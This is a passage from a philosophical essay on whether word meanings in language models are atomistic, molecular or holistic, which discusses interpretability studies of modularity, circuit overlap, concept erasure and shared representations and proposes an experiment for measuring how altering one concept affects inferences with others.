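This shows that one example of a stable meaning proves little. But the holist should be able to describe a speaker for whom changing the link to "frustrated" would change the meaning of "bachelor", just as attendance counts towards a grade because one class could make the difference for a student between a B and a C. If no such speaker is possible, the link is not a determinant of the meaning. Yen herself reports Devitt's view that any theory of meaning needs a principled basis for what it counts as a determinant, so the demand isn't special to molecularism.

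A difference of degree might be enough. The invented weights in the table show, on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, how much the meaning of "bachelor" would change if a speaker gave up each inference.

| Inference from "bachelor" to | Weights with a gap | Weights without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| "unmarried" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "male" | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| "adult" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "lives alone" | 0.03 | 0.30 |
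| "frustrated" | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With the first set of weights, any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.80 picks out the same three inferences. The difference is one of degree, but it is hardly arbitrary. With the second set, a cut-off of 0.4 picks out three inferences and a cut-off of 0.6 picks out two, and nothing about the weights favours either. (Researchers who look for circuits in language models face a similar choice.)

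Even the first set of weights is a problem for a strict molecularist. The inference to "frustrated" has a weight of 0.02, so it contributes to the meaning, and a holist can say that every inference counts. Molecularism would be strictly true only if most of the weights were zero, which amounts to a difference in kind after all. Graded local holism, by contrast, allows distant words to contribute, as long as all of them together matter less than the word's own cluster. So Yen's demand is fair to the molecularist, but a graded local holist does not have to meet it.

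She still has to say what the degrees measure. One suggestion is that they measure how central a belief is to everything else the speaker believes. Wayne Wright notes that this explains why "F = ma" can look analytic, since so much of physics rests on it. But hardly anything rests on "Bachelors are unmarried" or "Tuesdays come before Wednesdays", and these look even more like truths of meaning. Centrality therefore wrongly ranks "F = ma" above them.

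Another suggestion comes from Hilary Putnam's idea of a one-criterion concept, which people have only one way of applying. Fodor uses it to explain why "Bachelors are unmarried" seems analytic even if nothing is. He thinks the only way to find out whether Smith is a bachelor is to find out whether he is an unmarried man, and that people mistake this fact about how they find things out for a fact about meaning. Wright answers with the example of a telemarketer whose employer gives her a list of people to call and says they are all bachelors. If Smith is on the list, she can work out that he is a bachelor without thinking about marriage. Such methods are easy to invent, so counting them does not seem to measure how closely two meanings are connected.

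### From determinants to meanings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on meaning holism points out that even if the collapse argument succeeds, and every inference helps to determine what a word means, global holism does not follow. The entry distinguishes a word's meaning from its determinants, which are the facts that fix the meaning, such as the speaker's inferences. If every inference counts, a change in the determinants of one word changes the determinants of all the others. Global holism is the further claim that a change in the meaning of one word changes the meanings of all the others, and this follows only if different determinants never produce the same meaning.

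A toy model shows what happens without this assumption. Two words, A and B, each have a single number that stands for the determinants of the word's meaning. The words are connected, so B's number is always 14 more than A's. Each word's meaning is its number rounded to the nearest ten.

| Determinants of A | Determinants of B | Meaning of A | Meaning of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 36 | 20 | 40 |
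| 23 | 37 | 20 | 40 |
| 26 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

From the first row to the second, the determinants of both words change, but neither word's meaning does. From the second row to the third, the determinants of both change again, but only A's meaning changes. So A's meaning can change while B's stays the same, even though their determinants are completely interdependent. If the meanings were the unrounded numbers, A's meaning could not change without B's changing too.

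Whether real meanings are like the rounded numbers depends on what a meaning is. If a word's meaning is its total inferential role, every change in that role changes the meaning. But Lepore distinguishes this view from the weaker one that inferential role at least partly determines meaning, and giving up atomism commits someone only to the weaker view. The encyclopedia concludes that to show the function is one-to-one, a holist probably needs a positive theory of meaning and not just refutations of rival views.

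If the function is not one-to-one, the holist can also largely avoid the problems about learning and communication. This gives the holist the stability that made molecularism attractive, but it doesn't vindicate the molecularist's claim that only a few inferences count.

### Why Fodor chose atomism

Someone who accepts step 5 must choose between "all" and "none". In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore give a reason to reject "all" that doesn't depend on communication. Languages are compositional: the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words and how they fit together. Inferential roles do not seem to combine in this way. Suppose there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, only five things are both, and those five brown cows are the only dangerous things. Someone who knows this will think that a cow or a brown thing has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous,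 but that a brown cow is certain to be. Her inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" depends on what she believes about brown cows in particular, and apparently not on the roles of "brown" and "cow".

Block replies that a holist can include "dangerous if it is a cow" in the role of "brown". Together with "cow", this gives "dangerous", so the roles do combine. Anyone who leaves such conditional inferences out of the role of "brown" assumes that some inferences don't count toward meaning, which the holist denies.

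Fodor prefers atomism, the view that none of a word's inferential connections determine its meaning. On his theory, the mental word COW means cow because cows cause people to think it, and anything else that causes them to think it does so only because cows do. Fodor presents atomism as a fallback after the failure of theories based on inference, so Wright argues that we need a convincing case against molecularism before we have any reason to accept atomism.

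The main problem with atomism is that causes alone may not determine a meaning. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit, and a theory that mentions only causes has trouble explaining why "rabbit" means the first and not the second. The most plausible remedy is to look at the inferences people draw with the word. Lepore reports that Fodor later tried a solution of this kind, but finds it hard to see why it doesn't force Fodor to accept a principled difference among inferences after all.

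## Why cognitive modules are not clusters of meaning

Fodor, an atomist about meaning, also argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that perception and the recognition of spoken sentences depend on modules. A module in his sense deals with one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and develops and breaks down in characteristic ways. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. Fodor expected modules to have most of these features to some degree. The most important feature is encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind.

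His best-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, apparently because her visual system can't use that knowledge.

Functional specialisation is a weaker property than encapsulation. A part of a system is specialised if it matters much more to one kind of task than to others, whatever information it can use. For example, a radiologist specialises in reading scans but may consult the patient's whole file. If the hospital let her see only the scan, she would also be encapsulated.

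A claim about meaning does not follow from either property, because modularity concerns how a system processes information, while molecularism concerns what gives a word its meaning. A language model could have separate machinery for social and physical reasoning without "angry" and "buoyant" belonging to separate clusters of meaning.

### How the two questions come apart

A mind could have one encapsulated module for arithmetic and another for family relations. The meaning of "even" might depend only on "two" and "divide", and that of "grandmother" only on a few other family words. This mind would be modular, and molecularism would be true of its words.

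Now suppose that the meaning of every word in the arithmetic module depends on all the others, much as Gaifman thinks people must understand the natural numbers as a whole system. The module is still encapsulated, but meaning inside it is holistic. Meanings in one module could even depend on another module, because a module need not have access to whatever fixes the meanings of its symbols. A vending machine, for example, recognises a ten-euro note by its size and markings and has no information about prices elsewhere, but the note's value still depends on the whole economy.

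A mind without modules could also have words whose meanings depend on only a few connections to other words. A detective trying to find out whether Smith is a bachelor might use anything she knows, including facts about tax law or the pale band of skin on his finger. A molecularist can still hold that only the connections to "unmarried" and "man" help to fix what she means by "bachelor". A global holist would say that all her beliefs do, and if he is right, neither her reasoning nor her meanings divide into parts.

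Since all four combinations are coherent, whether a mind has modules doesn't settle whether molecularism is true of its words. A theory of meaning could connect the two questions by holding that a symbol's meaning consists only of the inferences that one module makes with it. Encapsulation would then prevent words outside the module from affecting that meaning. But this is a substantial claim about meaning that no discovery about processing establishes, and the module might still contain thousands of words.

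Fodor's own position shows that the questions can have quite different answers. He thinks the systems that take in perceptual information and spoken sentences are modular, but that the formation of beliefs is not, because anything a person knows may turn out to bear on anything else, and because how well the evidence supports a belief depends partly on the whole system of beliefs. Cozzo's archaeologists, who need some botany to date megaliths, are a good example. But Fodor takes this holism to be about evidence and remains an atomist about what "megalith" means.

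### Separating language from reasoning

The architecture of a standard transformer does not encapsulate anything by subject, because every block reads from the same residual stream. If some parts specialise in grammar and others in arithmetic, training must have produced that specialisation.

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues gave researchers a reason to look for such a division. They distinguished formal competence, knowing how to put language together correctly, from functional competence, using it to achieve things in the world. In their view, separate networks in the human brain support the two. They suggested that language models would need a similar division of labour to succeed at real-life language use, though they accepted that a differently organised system could in principle behave the same way.

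Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for this division with a method from neuroscience. Neuroscientists locate the language network in a person's brain by finding the regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words, and the team used the same kind of contrast to pick out units in a language model. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), ablating these units significantly impaired the model's performance on linguistic tasks. The team had mixed results when it extended the method to reasoning. One possible reason is that the method selects units by how they respond, and a unit can respond strongly to a kind of text without contributing much to the model's answer.

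In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits instead. They found the circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in each of five models. If a model had a single language network like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap a great deal with one another and very little with those for functional tasks. The formal circuits overlapped little with the functional ones, but they also overlapped little with one another, so there was no sign of one network that handles language in general.

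They obtained a different result when they tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They kept the circuit's activity intact and overwrote everything outside it with activity from an input that calls for a different answer. Circuits performed other tasks of their own type, formal or functional, better than tasks of the other type. Two circuits can apparently share few connections and still do similar work, perhaps because the few they share matter a great deal. Whether a model separates language from reasoning therefore depends partly on how one measures separation.

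The distinction between formal and functional competence also assumes an answer to a question that divides molecularists from their critics. Hanna and colleagues include word meanings in formal competence and count general conceptual knowledge as functional. But Quine's followers doubt that anyone can separate what a speaker knows about the word "sapphire" from what she knows about sapphires. A researcher who classifies a test of whether sapphires are gems as a language task has already separated the two before examining the model.

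### Four domains in six models

"Functional competence" covers abilities as different as arithmetic and understanding other people. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) therefore divided reasoning into three domains and treated language as a fourth. They chose these domains because neuroscientists associate each with a different network in the human brain, though for many of the tasks nobody has checked which network people use.

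The study covers 46 tasks and six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The language tasks include making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word. The formal tasks include arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short computer program will print. The physical tasks include judging whether an object will float, and the social tasks include judging how someone feels.

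Each task consists of pairs of inputs that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, Ali feels joyful if he "just won the competition" and sad if he "just lost" it. Han and colleagues used attribution to estimate how much each neuron in the MLP blocks contributes to the right answer, and selected the top 0.1% for each task. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for at least one.

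The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, where each set has 1,311 neurons, the figures were 11.1% and 3.2%, so two tasks share roughly 260 neurons within a domain and 80 across domains. Two sets of this size drawn at random from all the model's neurons would share only one or two. Different domains therefore use largely different neurons, but they share far more than chance would produce.

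A clustering program given only the overlaps grouped the tasks nearly as the researchers had. Its agreement with the four domains was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the neurons for the different domains were in the same middle and late layers of the network, though language neurons were also common in the early layers.

Attribution only estimates a neuron's effect, so Han and colleagues also overwrote the activity of the top neurons for one task while the model performed a different task. For example, they might take the top neurons for a task about emotions and ask the model whether Ali is Wei's boss, given that Ali gives Wei orders. They would then replace those neurons' activity with the activity they have when the prompt says that Ali takes orders from Wei. If the neurons matter to the second task, this should push the model towards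 the wrong answer. On average, the intervention lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

The table gives the results by domain. The last two columns show how much accuracy fell, in percentage points, when the researchers overwrote neurons selected for a task in that domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
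|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language is the most separate domain. Social reasoning is the least convincing, because the difference between its two losses was not statistically significant.

The size of the losses depends heavily on the kind of intervention. Overwriting a neuron with its value for the opposite answer does more than remove its contribution, because it also supplies misleading information. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, this lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to their average activity lowered it by only 8.0. For physical reasoning, the figures were 14.9 and 1.8. The losses were still larger within a domain than outside it,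 so some specialisation remains. But the model could evidently do most of what these tasks require without the neurons' usual contribution.

The choice of the top 0.1% matters too. With a cut-off of 0.05%, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them. The ratio fell to 2.1 at 1% and to 1.4 at 5%. Larger sets are bound to overlap more, which explains part of the fall. Han and colleagues also suggest that the most important neurons are the most specialised and that less important ones serve many kinds of task. There is probably no natural boundary around the neurons that serve one domain, so if these are modules, membership in them is a matter of degree.

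### Checking for a spurious division

The division might have come from the tasks rather than the models. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but fell below chance in every domain of reasoning, mostly because it preferred the same answer for both inputs in a pair. Its neurons showed a weak division into domains, which nearly vanished when the researchers left out the language tasks. GPT-2 thus shows little sign of separate machinery for the physical and social reasoning it can't do. This is good evidence that the tasks alone don't produce the division, but GPT-2 differs from the other models in too many ways for the comparison to show that competence produces it.

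They also considered whether the tasks in a domain simply use similar words. Social tasks, for instance, mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. When they grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of their neurons, agreement with the four domains was at best 0.39. After they controlled for this similarity, tasks in the same domain still overlapped more, though the effect was much smaller with the best measure of sentence meaning than with the other measures.

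This check strengthens the case that the neurons are specialised for kinds of reasoning, but it makes them less useful to a graded local holist. If tasks had shared neurons mainly because they used related words, the sharing might have been a first hint of the clusters of meaning she expects. It is weaker evidence about particular words to the extent that it reflects the kind of reasoning involved.

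### Specialised parts and common information

These experiments all measure how much an intervention harms performance on various tasks, so none of them tests for encapsulation. A radiologist's absence would harm a hospital's work on scans whether or not she had been allowed to read the files. A test for encapsulation has to examine what information a part can use.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) bears on this more directly. The title refers to a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work largely in isolation, but a small amount of information enters a "workspace" that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated a direction in the residual stream for each token in the model's vocabulary. Activity in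 that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce the token at that point or later.

One experiment used prompts for different facts about the same country, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". The researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in the middle layers and changed nothing else. They made the same change for every prompt, and the model then gave China's capital, language or continent correctly. Whatever parts of the model retrieve these facts apparently all use the same representation of the country.

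The effect is less reliable than this example suggests. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange made the expected answer the most probable one in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101 trials. It worked best for countries. It worked poorly for number words, mostly because the model had hardly represented the number in this form. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the method may have found the wrong directions for them.

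Other tasks did not use the common representation. When the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The results were similar across all eight passages.

This looks a little like the Müller-Lyer illusion, since information that governs what the model reports has no effect on how it continues the text. But this doesn't show that the process that continues the text is encapsulated, because the experiment altered one representation of the language and the process may have been using another. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that processing outside the workspace consists of encapsulated modules.

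Their findings are compatible with those of Han and colleagues. A model might have neurons that specialise in social or physical reasoning but all use the same representation of France. The two studies examined different models and different kinds of parts, so it is unclear whether any one model is organised this way. But specialisation of the kind Han and colleagues found gives no reason to think that the information each domain uses is unavailable to the others.

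### One word in several domains

Inferences involving the word "promise" can require different kinds of reasoning. If Ali promised to help Wei move house and then stayed in bed, a model needs social reasoning to predict how Wei will feel and legal reasoning to decide whether Wei can sue. The legal answer will probably depend on whether Wei gave or agreed to give anything in return. But the model needs only logic to infer "Ali will come" from "Ali keeps all his promises" and "Ali promised to come".

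Even if a model uses largely separate neurons for three tasks that involve the word "promise", the word need not have three meanings. If it had, the meaning of "promise" would change partway through an argument that Wei is angry because Ali broke his promise, but can't sue because the promise was not a contract. Ordinarily we would say that the argument draws different conclusions about the same promise. A molecularist could say that a few inferences, perhaps including the one from "Ali promised to come" to "Ali undertook to come", fix the word's meaning in all three tasks. An atomist and a holist could each accept the same facts about the neurons but explain the meaning differently.

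In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) gave five models expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" and asked them either to calculate the result or to write the expression out in words. The two tasks used mostly different circuits, although the expressions were the same. Calculating with numerals and calculating with number words used relatively similar circuits. The separation was not complete, since in one model the circuit for writing expressions out could also do the calculations reasonably well. Still, the circuits depended more on the task than on the words and symbols in the input. Anyone who inferred separate meanings from separate circuits would have to say that "2" changes its meaning when a model writes it out in words instead of calculating with it.

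Shared neurons also do not show that one meaning depends on another. In the study by Han and colleagues, the language domain includes both subject-verb agreement and judgements that sapphires are gems. If these tasks share neurons, that is no reason to think the meaning of "gem" depends on the rule for forming plural verbs. Similarly, social reasoning can involve both "angry" and "boss" without the meaning of "angry" depending on that of "boss".

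The domains are also too large to be the clusters that a molecularist or graded local holist has in mind. If a vocabulary of 30,000 words were divided evenly among four domains, each would contain 7,500 words. Even if every meaning depended on all the others in its domain and on none outside it, "crimson" might have thousands of prerequisites. To find out whether it has only a few, one would have to compare the effects of changing one word on a model's use of others, within a domain and across several.

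## What would count as evidence inside a network

Even if changing one concept inside a model alters how it uses others, the result bears on meaning only with the help of a further premise:

*If inferential role fixes meaning, and changing a model's representation of A alters the inferences it draws with B, then B's meaning depends on A's to that extent.*

Any argument from mechanism to molecularism needs a bridging premise like this one, which makes the large assumption that inferences help determine content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, what it represents. A vehicle might get its content from its relations to things in the environment, to the system's behaviour, to its training examples or to other vehicles. Someone who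 thinks that relations to the environment alone determine content can accept any result about inferences and remain an atomist.

The distinction also matters for the rest of the premise, because a researcher can change only vehicles, while the conclusion requires a change in content. If someone spills coffee on a page, a reader may draw the wrong conclusions from it, but the words still mean the same thing.

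### Damage, shared machinery and belief

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) made an image generator forget one concept at a time and tested how well it could still draw others. Its pictures of oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) got worse whichever concept they erased, even Taylor Swift. Before any erasure, the generator had drawn these two things recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the rest. The worse pictures of oboes after erasing Taylor Swift don't show that the concept of an oboe depends on her.

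The damage from an edit can also be local. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) explores the hypothesis that models store related entities close together and that editing one fact distorts the arrangement around it. If so, altering a concept would disrupt its neighbours most, even if their meanings did not depend on it. Large edits make the damage worse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a check on published methods of erasing concepts. At medium strength, between 44.7% and 100% of the edited activations had sizes outside the normal range, while weaker edits left some of the concept in place.

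Researchers can distinguish dependence between meanings from damage to the model by replacing a representation instead of removing it. Suppose a researcher gives "sister" the representation of "brother". If the meaning of "aunt" depends on that of "sister", the model should start to infer that Ann's aunt is a man. If it makes an unrelated error about Ann's aunt instead, the researcher has probably just damaged the model.

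A second objection is that A and B may share general machinery. Models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, set out the consequence. Let f₁ and f₂ be the directions of two features, each of length 1, and suppose that later parts of the model read a feature's strength by projecting the stream onto its direction. Adding δ to the first feature then changes the reading of the second by

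δ × (f₁ · f₂).

If the overlap f₁ · f₂ is 0.1 and δ is 3, the second reading changes by 0.3, whatever the two features stand for. Miller and colleagues retrained a small model with a penalty on such overlaps. Changing one feature then affected others less, and the model stayed about as accurate on mathematical problems. In a problem about a man called Mike who writes letters, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one associated with the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still calculated the right number of pages. If training can remove an overlap without harming the model's reasoning, that overlap was probably not part of what the words meant.

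Words with unrelated meanings also share grammatical information, such as their part of speech. *LEACE* (2023) reports that erasing part-of-speech information made language models much worse at predicting text, while erasing a randomly chosen part of the activations had little or no effect. An edit to "buy" that also removed the information that it is a verb might therefore harm both "sell" and "boil". Comparison with a random edit of the same size would not reveal this problem, so a researcher also needs a comparison with unrelated verbs.

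The objection about belief is harder to answer with better experimental design. The bridging premise covers every inference with B, and a molecularist thinks that most of these reflect belief. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) shows that a model's dispositions may not match what a word means in context. Its prompts gave familiar words temporary new definitions. In all 11 model settings tested, the words' ordinary associations still interfered, and a model could give some extra probability to a familiar continuation even when it produced the requested answer. It seems more natural to say that an old habit had survived a change of meaning, but someone who measured only these probabilities might conclude that the word had kept part of its old meaning. A molecularist can therefore accept the premise only for constitutive inferences, and she has to say which those are before the experiment.

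### A table of effects

A suitable measurement would go like this:

1. Choose several concepts from each supposed cluster and many from elsewhere. Match them for word class and frequency.
2. For each concept, list test inferences, such as the one from "Bob sold the bike to Ann" to "Ann owns the bike". Keep the supposedly constitutive inferences apart from the others.
3. Find the model's representation of one concept, and confirm that changing it changes the inferences the model draws with that concept.
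4. Make the same change while the model works through the test inferences for every concept, including those that never mention the altered one.
5. Record the share of each concept's test inferences on which the model changes its answer.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with changes of equal size in random directions, and subtract the average result.
7. Do the same for every other concept.

The third step is necessary because researchers often label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) points out that such a label may describe when the feature is active but not what it causes. That study also used up to 50 random directions of matched size as controls.

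The test inferences for "sell" should not contain the word "buy". Otherwise, altering "buy" would disrupt the inference from "Bob sold the bike to Ann" to "Ann bought the bike" simply because the model would no longer process the conclusion correctly, just as altering "Australia" would disrupt "Koalas live in Australia". This restriction excludes the inference from "sold" to "bought", which may be what connects the two meanings on a molecularist's view. But inferences that mention both concepts would change on anyone's view, so they can't be used to decide between the theories.

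Here is an invented example with two clusters of three verbs each. Suppose altering "buy" changes the model's answers to 39 of 100 test inferences for "sell", and random changes of the same size alter 3 on average. The effect of "buy" on "sell" is then (39 − 3)/100 = 0.36. Each row gives the effects of altering one concept.

| Altered concept | "buy" | "sell" | "lend" | "boil" | "freeze" | "melt" |
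|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "buy" | – | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| "sell" | 0.34 | – | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "lend" | 0.24 | 0.26 | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| "boil" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | – | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| "freeze" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | – | 0.32 |
| "melt" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.31 | – |

The mean effect is 0.30 within the clusters and 0.02 between them. This pattern fits graded local holism, but the table leaves out nearly all of the vocabulary.

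### Ten thousand small effects

Suppose the model has 10,000 concepts outside the cluster of "sell", each with a mean effect of 0.02. If we add up the effects, the cluster's "buy" and "lend" contribute 2 × 0.30 = 0.60, the same as 30 outside concepts, while all the outside concepts together contribute 10,000 × 0.02 = 200.

But a total of 200 makes no sense on a scale whose maximum is 1. Effects don't simply add up, because different changes may alter the same inferences. If all 10,000 changes affected the same two fragile inferences out of 100, making them all at once would have an effect of only 0.02. If instead each change altered two inferences at random, independently of the rest, 35 of them would be enough to alter about half the inferences. Addition can also give too low a figure. If either of two concepts can do the work of the other, altering each one separately may have no effect,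 although altering both would have a large one. (Networks compensate for missing parts in a similar way.)

The local holist would like to compare equal numbers of words, such as "buy" and "lend" against two unrelated verbs, while the global holist would compare the cluster with everything outside it. Both comparisons are informative, but graded local holism as defined earlier includes the claim that all the outside words together matter less than the rest of the cluster, so its defender can't rely on averages.

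Researchers couldn't expect a model to work after altering 10,000 of its concepts at once, but they could alter random groups of 2, 20 and 200 outside concepts, with controls of equal size for each group. If the effect on "sell" levelled off well below the effect of altering "buy" and "lend" together, this would be some evidence for local holism. If the effect kept rising with group size and the effect of the controls didn't, the evidence would favour global holism.

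Small effects are also hard to measure. If they did add up, the outside total would stay below 0.60 only if the mean effect were below 0.00006, or about one changed answer in 17,000. To detect an effect that small, the researcher would have to measure shifts in probability instead of changed answers, and such shifts may show only that an old association has weakened slightly.

### What each view predicts

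| View | Expected effects | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomism | None in particular, unless inferences help to fix meaning | Given the bridging premise, any effect on constitutive inferences that damage and shared machinery don't explain |
| Graded local holism | Large effects in both directions within small clusters, and small ones from outside even when combined | No clusters, mostly one-way effects, or a larger combined effect from outside |
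| Global holism | Some effect of every concept on every other | Many effects of zero in a very sensitive test |

The atomist's row shows how much depends on the bridging premise. She thinks that inferences with "sell" can change while its meaning stays the same, so she takes the table to be about beliefs. She would rather test whether the model still applies a word to the right things. Models that take images as well as text allow tests of both inference and application. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) changed representations of concepts in such a model and redirected its answers to both direct questions about a picture and questions that required a further inference. If altering "cat" left a model able to recognise dogs but changed what it inferred about them, an atomist could still say that "dog" had kept its meaning.

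The invented table also fits global holism, because no entry is zero and global holism predicts very little about the size of the effects. Even zeros would not refute a holist who thinks that different patterns of inference can produce the same meaning. A strict molecularist expects many zeros and, like Dummett, accepts one-way effects.

### Studies that come close

Most experiments on the structure of language models test tasks, not concepts. For example, in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave a model sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Ablating eight chosen attention heads lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets of heads matched for size and layer. This is good evidence that those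 heads help the model weigh reports. But they may do so whatever the reports are about, so the result doesn't show whether "open" depends on "closed". A test of concepts would alter "closed" and check whether the model's inferences with "open" change.

No published study appears to have run the full concept-level test on a language model. The closest match to the table comes from Bui and colleagues, who erased concepts from an image generator. They used 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. After each erasure, they generated 500 pictures of every concept and measured how many a classifier still recognised. Apart from the oboes and bell cotes, erasing a concept strongly affected only related ones, and the effects between two concepts were often asymmetric. The effects also depended on what replaced the erased concept. Replacing English springers with another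 breed of spaniel harmed other concepts less than replacing them with nothing.

The losses only partly track relatedness. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports results for several ways of erasing "cat" from an image generator. With one of them, recognition of kittens fell from 100% to 29% and recognition of panthers from 84% to 42%, but recognition of tigers fell only from 100% to 94%. Hot air balloons and houses stayed at 100%. Someone who identifies meaning with inferential role also can't apply the bridging premise directly to these results, because drawing a tiger is not an inference.

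Among studies of language models, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, come closest. They tested versions of Llama3-8B that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge, using 352,961 multiple-choice questions on topics at various distances from the forgotten ones. They measured the effect on a topic c as

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c),

where U is accuracy and θ and θ′ are the model before and after the training. Averaging over topics at the same distance gives a curve. For all eight training methods, the losses were largest near the forgotten topics and smaller further away, though they did not disappear.

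The curves depended mainly on the training method, although they look like what a graded local holist would expect. Different methods gave different curves for the same model, while each of the two methods that Rinberg and colleagues tried on other families of models gave nearly the same curves across families. The models may all have learned much the same concepts, but then different methods should have revealed the same dependence between those concepts. The questions also test recall of facts, which a molecularist would mostly count as belief rather than meaning. The study measures distance by the similarity of Wikipedia articles, and a related ranking places an album called Agent Orange and the blood orange among the neighbours of the herbicide Agent Orange, so this measure may not track closeness in meaning.

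*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar dependence on method. Five ways of erasing concepts such as Harry Potter from a small Gemma model left it with 14% to 25% of its original accuracy on the erased concept, but with anywhere from 38% to 84% of its accuracy on similar subjects. A researcher who had used only the least selective method would have greatly overestimated how much those subjects depended on the erased concept.

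Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, included a better control for damage. They removed features of a concept from the vectors that represent its words at the start of the network, and compared this with adding noise to the same vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit reduced accuracy on the concept much more than noise did (to 45.8%, compared with 76.9%), but reduced accuracy on similar subjects only slightly more (to 85.4%, compared with 90.6%). Because the similar subjects share a single score, the result doesn't show which of them were affected.

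Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, strengthened 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features in later layers changed by more than a set amount. But he chose the features partly by how often they were active, not by which concepts they stood for, and he didn't test any inferences.

Other researchers have tried replacing a concept's content, as in the "sister" and "aunt" example, but they mostly tested inferences about the altered concept itself. *TAXI* (2024) moves a subject into a new category, then tests whether the model changes the properties that should change and keeps those that both categories share. This method would be good for drawing up lists of test inferences. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) changes the definition of a concept such as "publisher" and considers whether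 an example such as Victoria University Press should still belong to it. When *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) applied a test of this kind, the models generally kept classing the old examples under the redefined concept. The edits had apparently changed the definition a model would give but not how it used the word. On an inferential account, the meaning had hardly changed, so finding no effect on other concepts would not have shown that they were independent of the edited one.

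## Features and circuits for particular concepts

The days of the week look like an ideal local cluster. It is hard to see how anyone could know what "Tuesday" means without knowing that it comes after Monday and before Wednesday. The same reasoning applies to the other days, so the meanings of all seven seem to depend on one another. None of this requires knowing about unrelated things such as koalas. The days also pass Dummett's test for a range, because replacing one with another in a meaningful sentence rarely makes it nonsensical. The months are similar. These words are therefore a good place to look for small groups of interdependent meanings in a language model.

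### Days and months in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked whether a feature has to be a single direction in a model's activations. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the activations for the seven days lie near the corners of a heptagon, in calendar order, and that those for the twelve months lie near the corners of a dodecagon. If we number the days from 0 to 6, day α has the position

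(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

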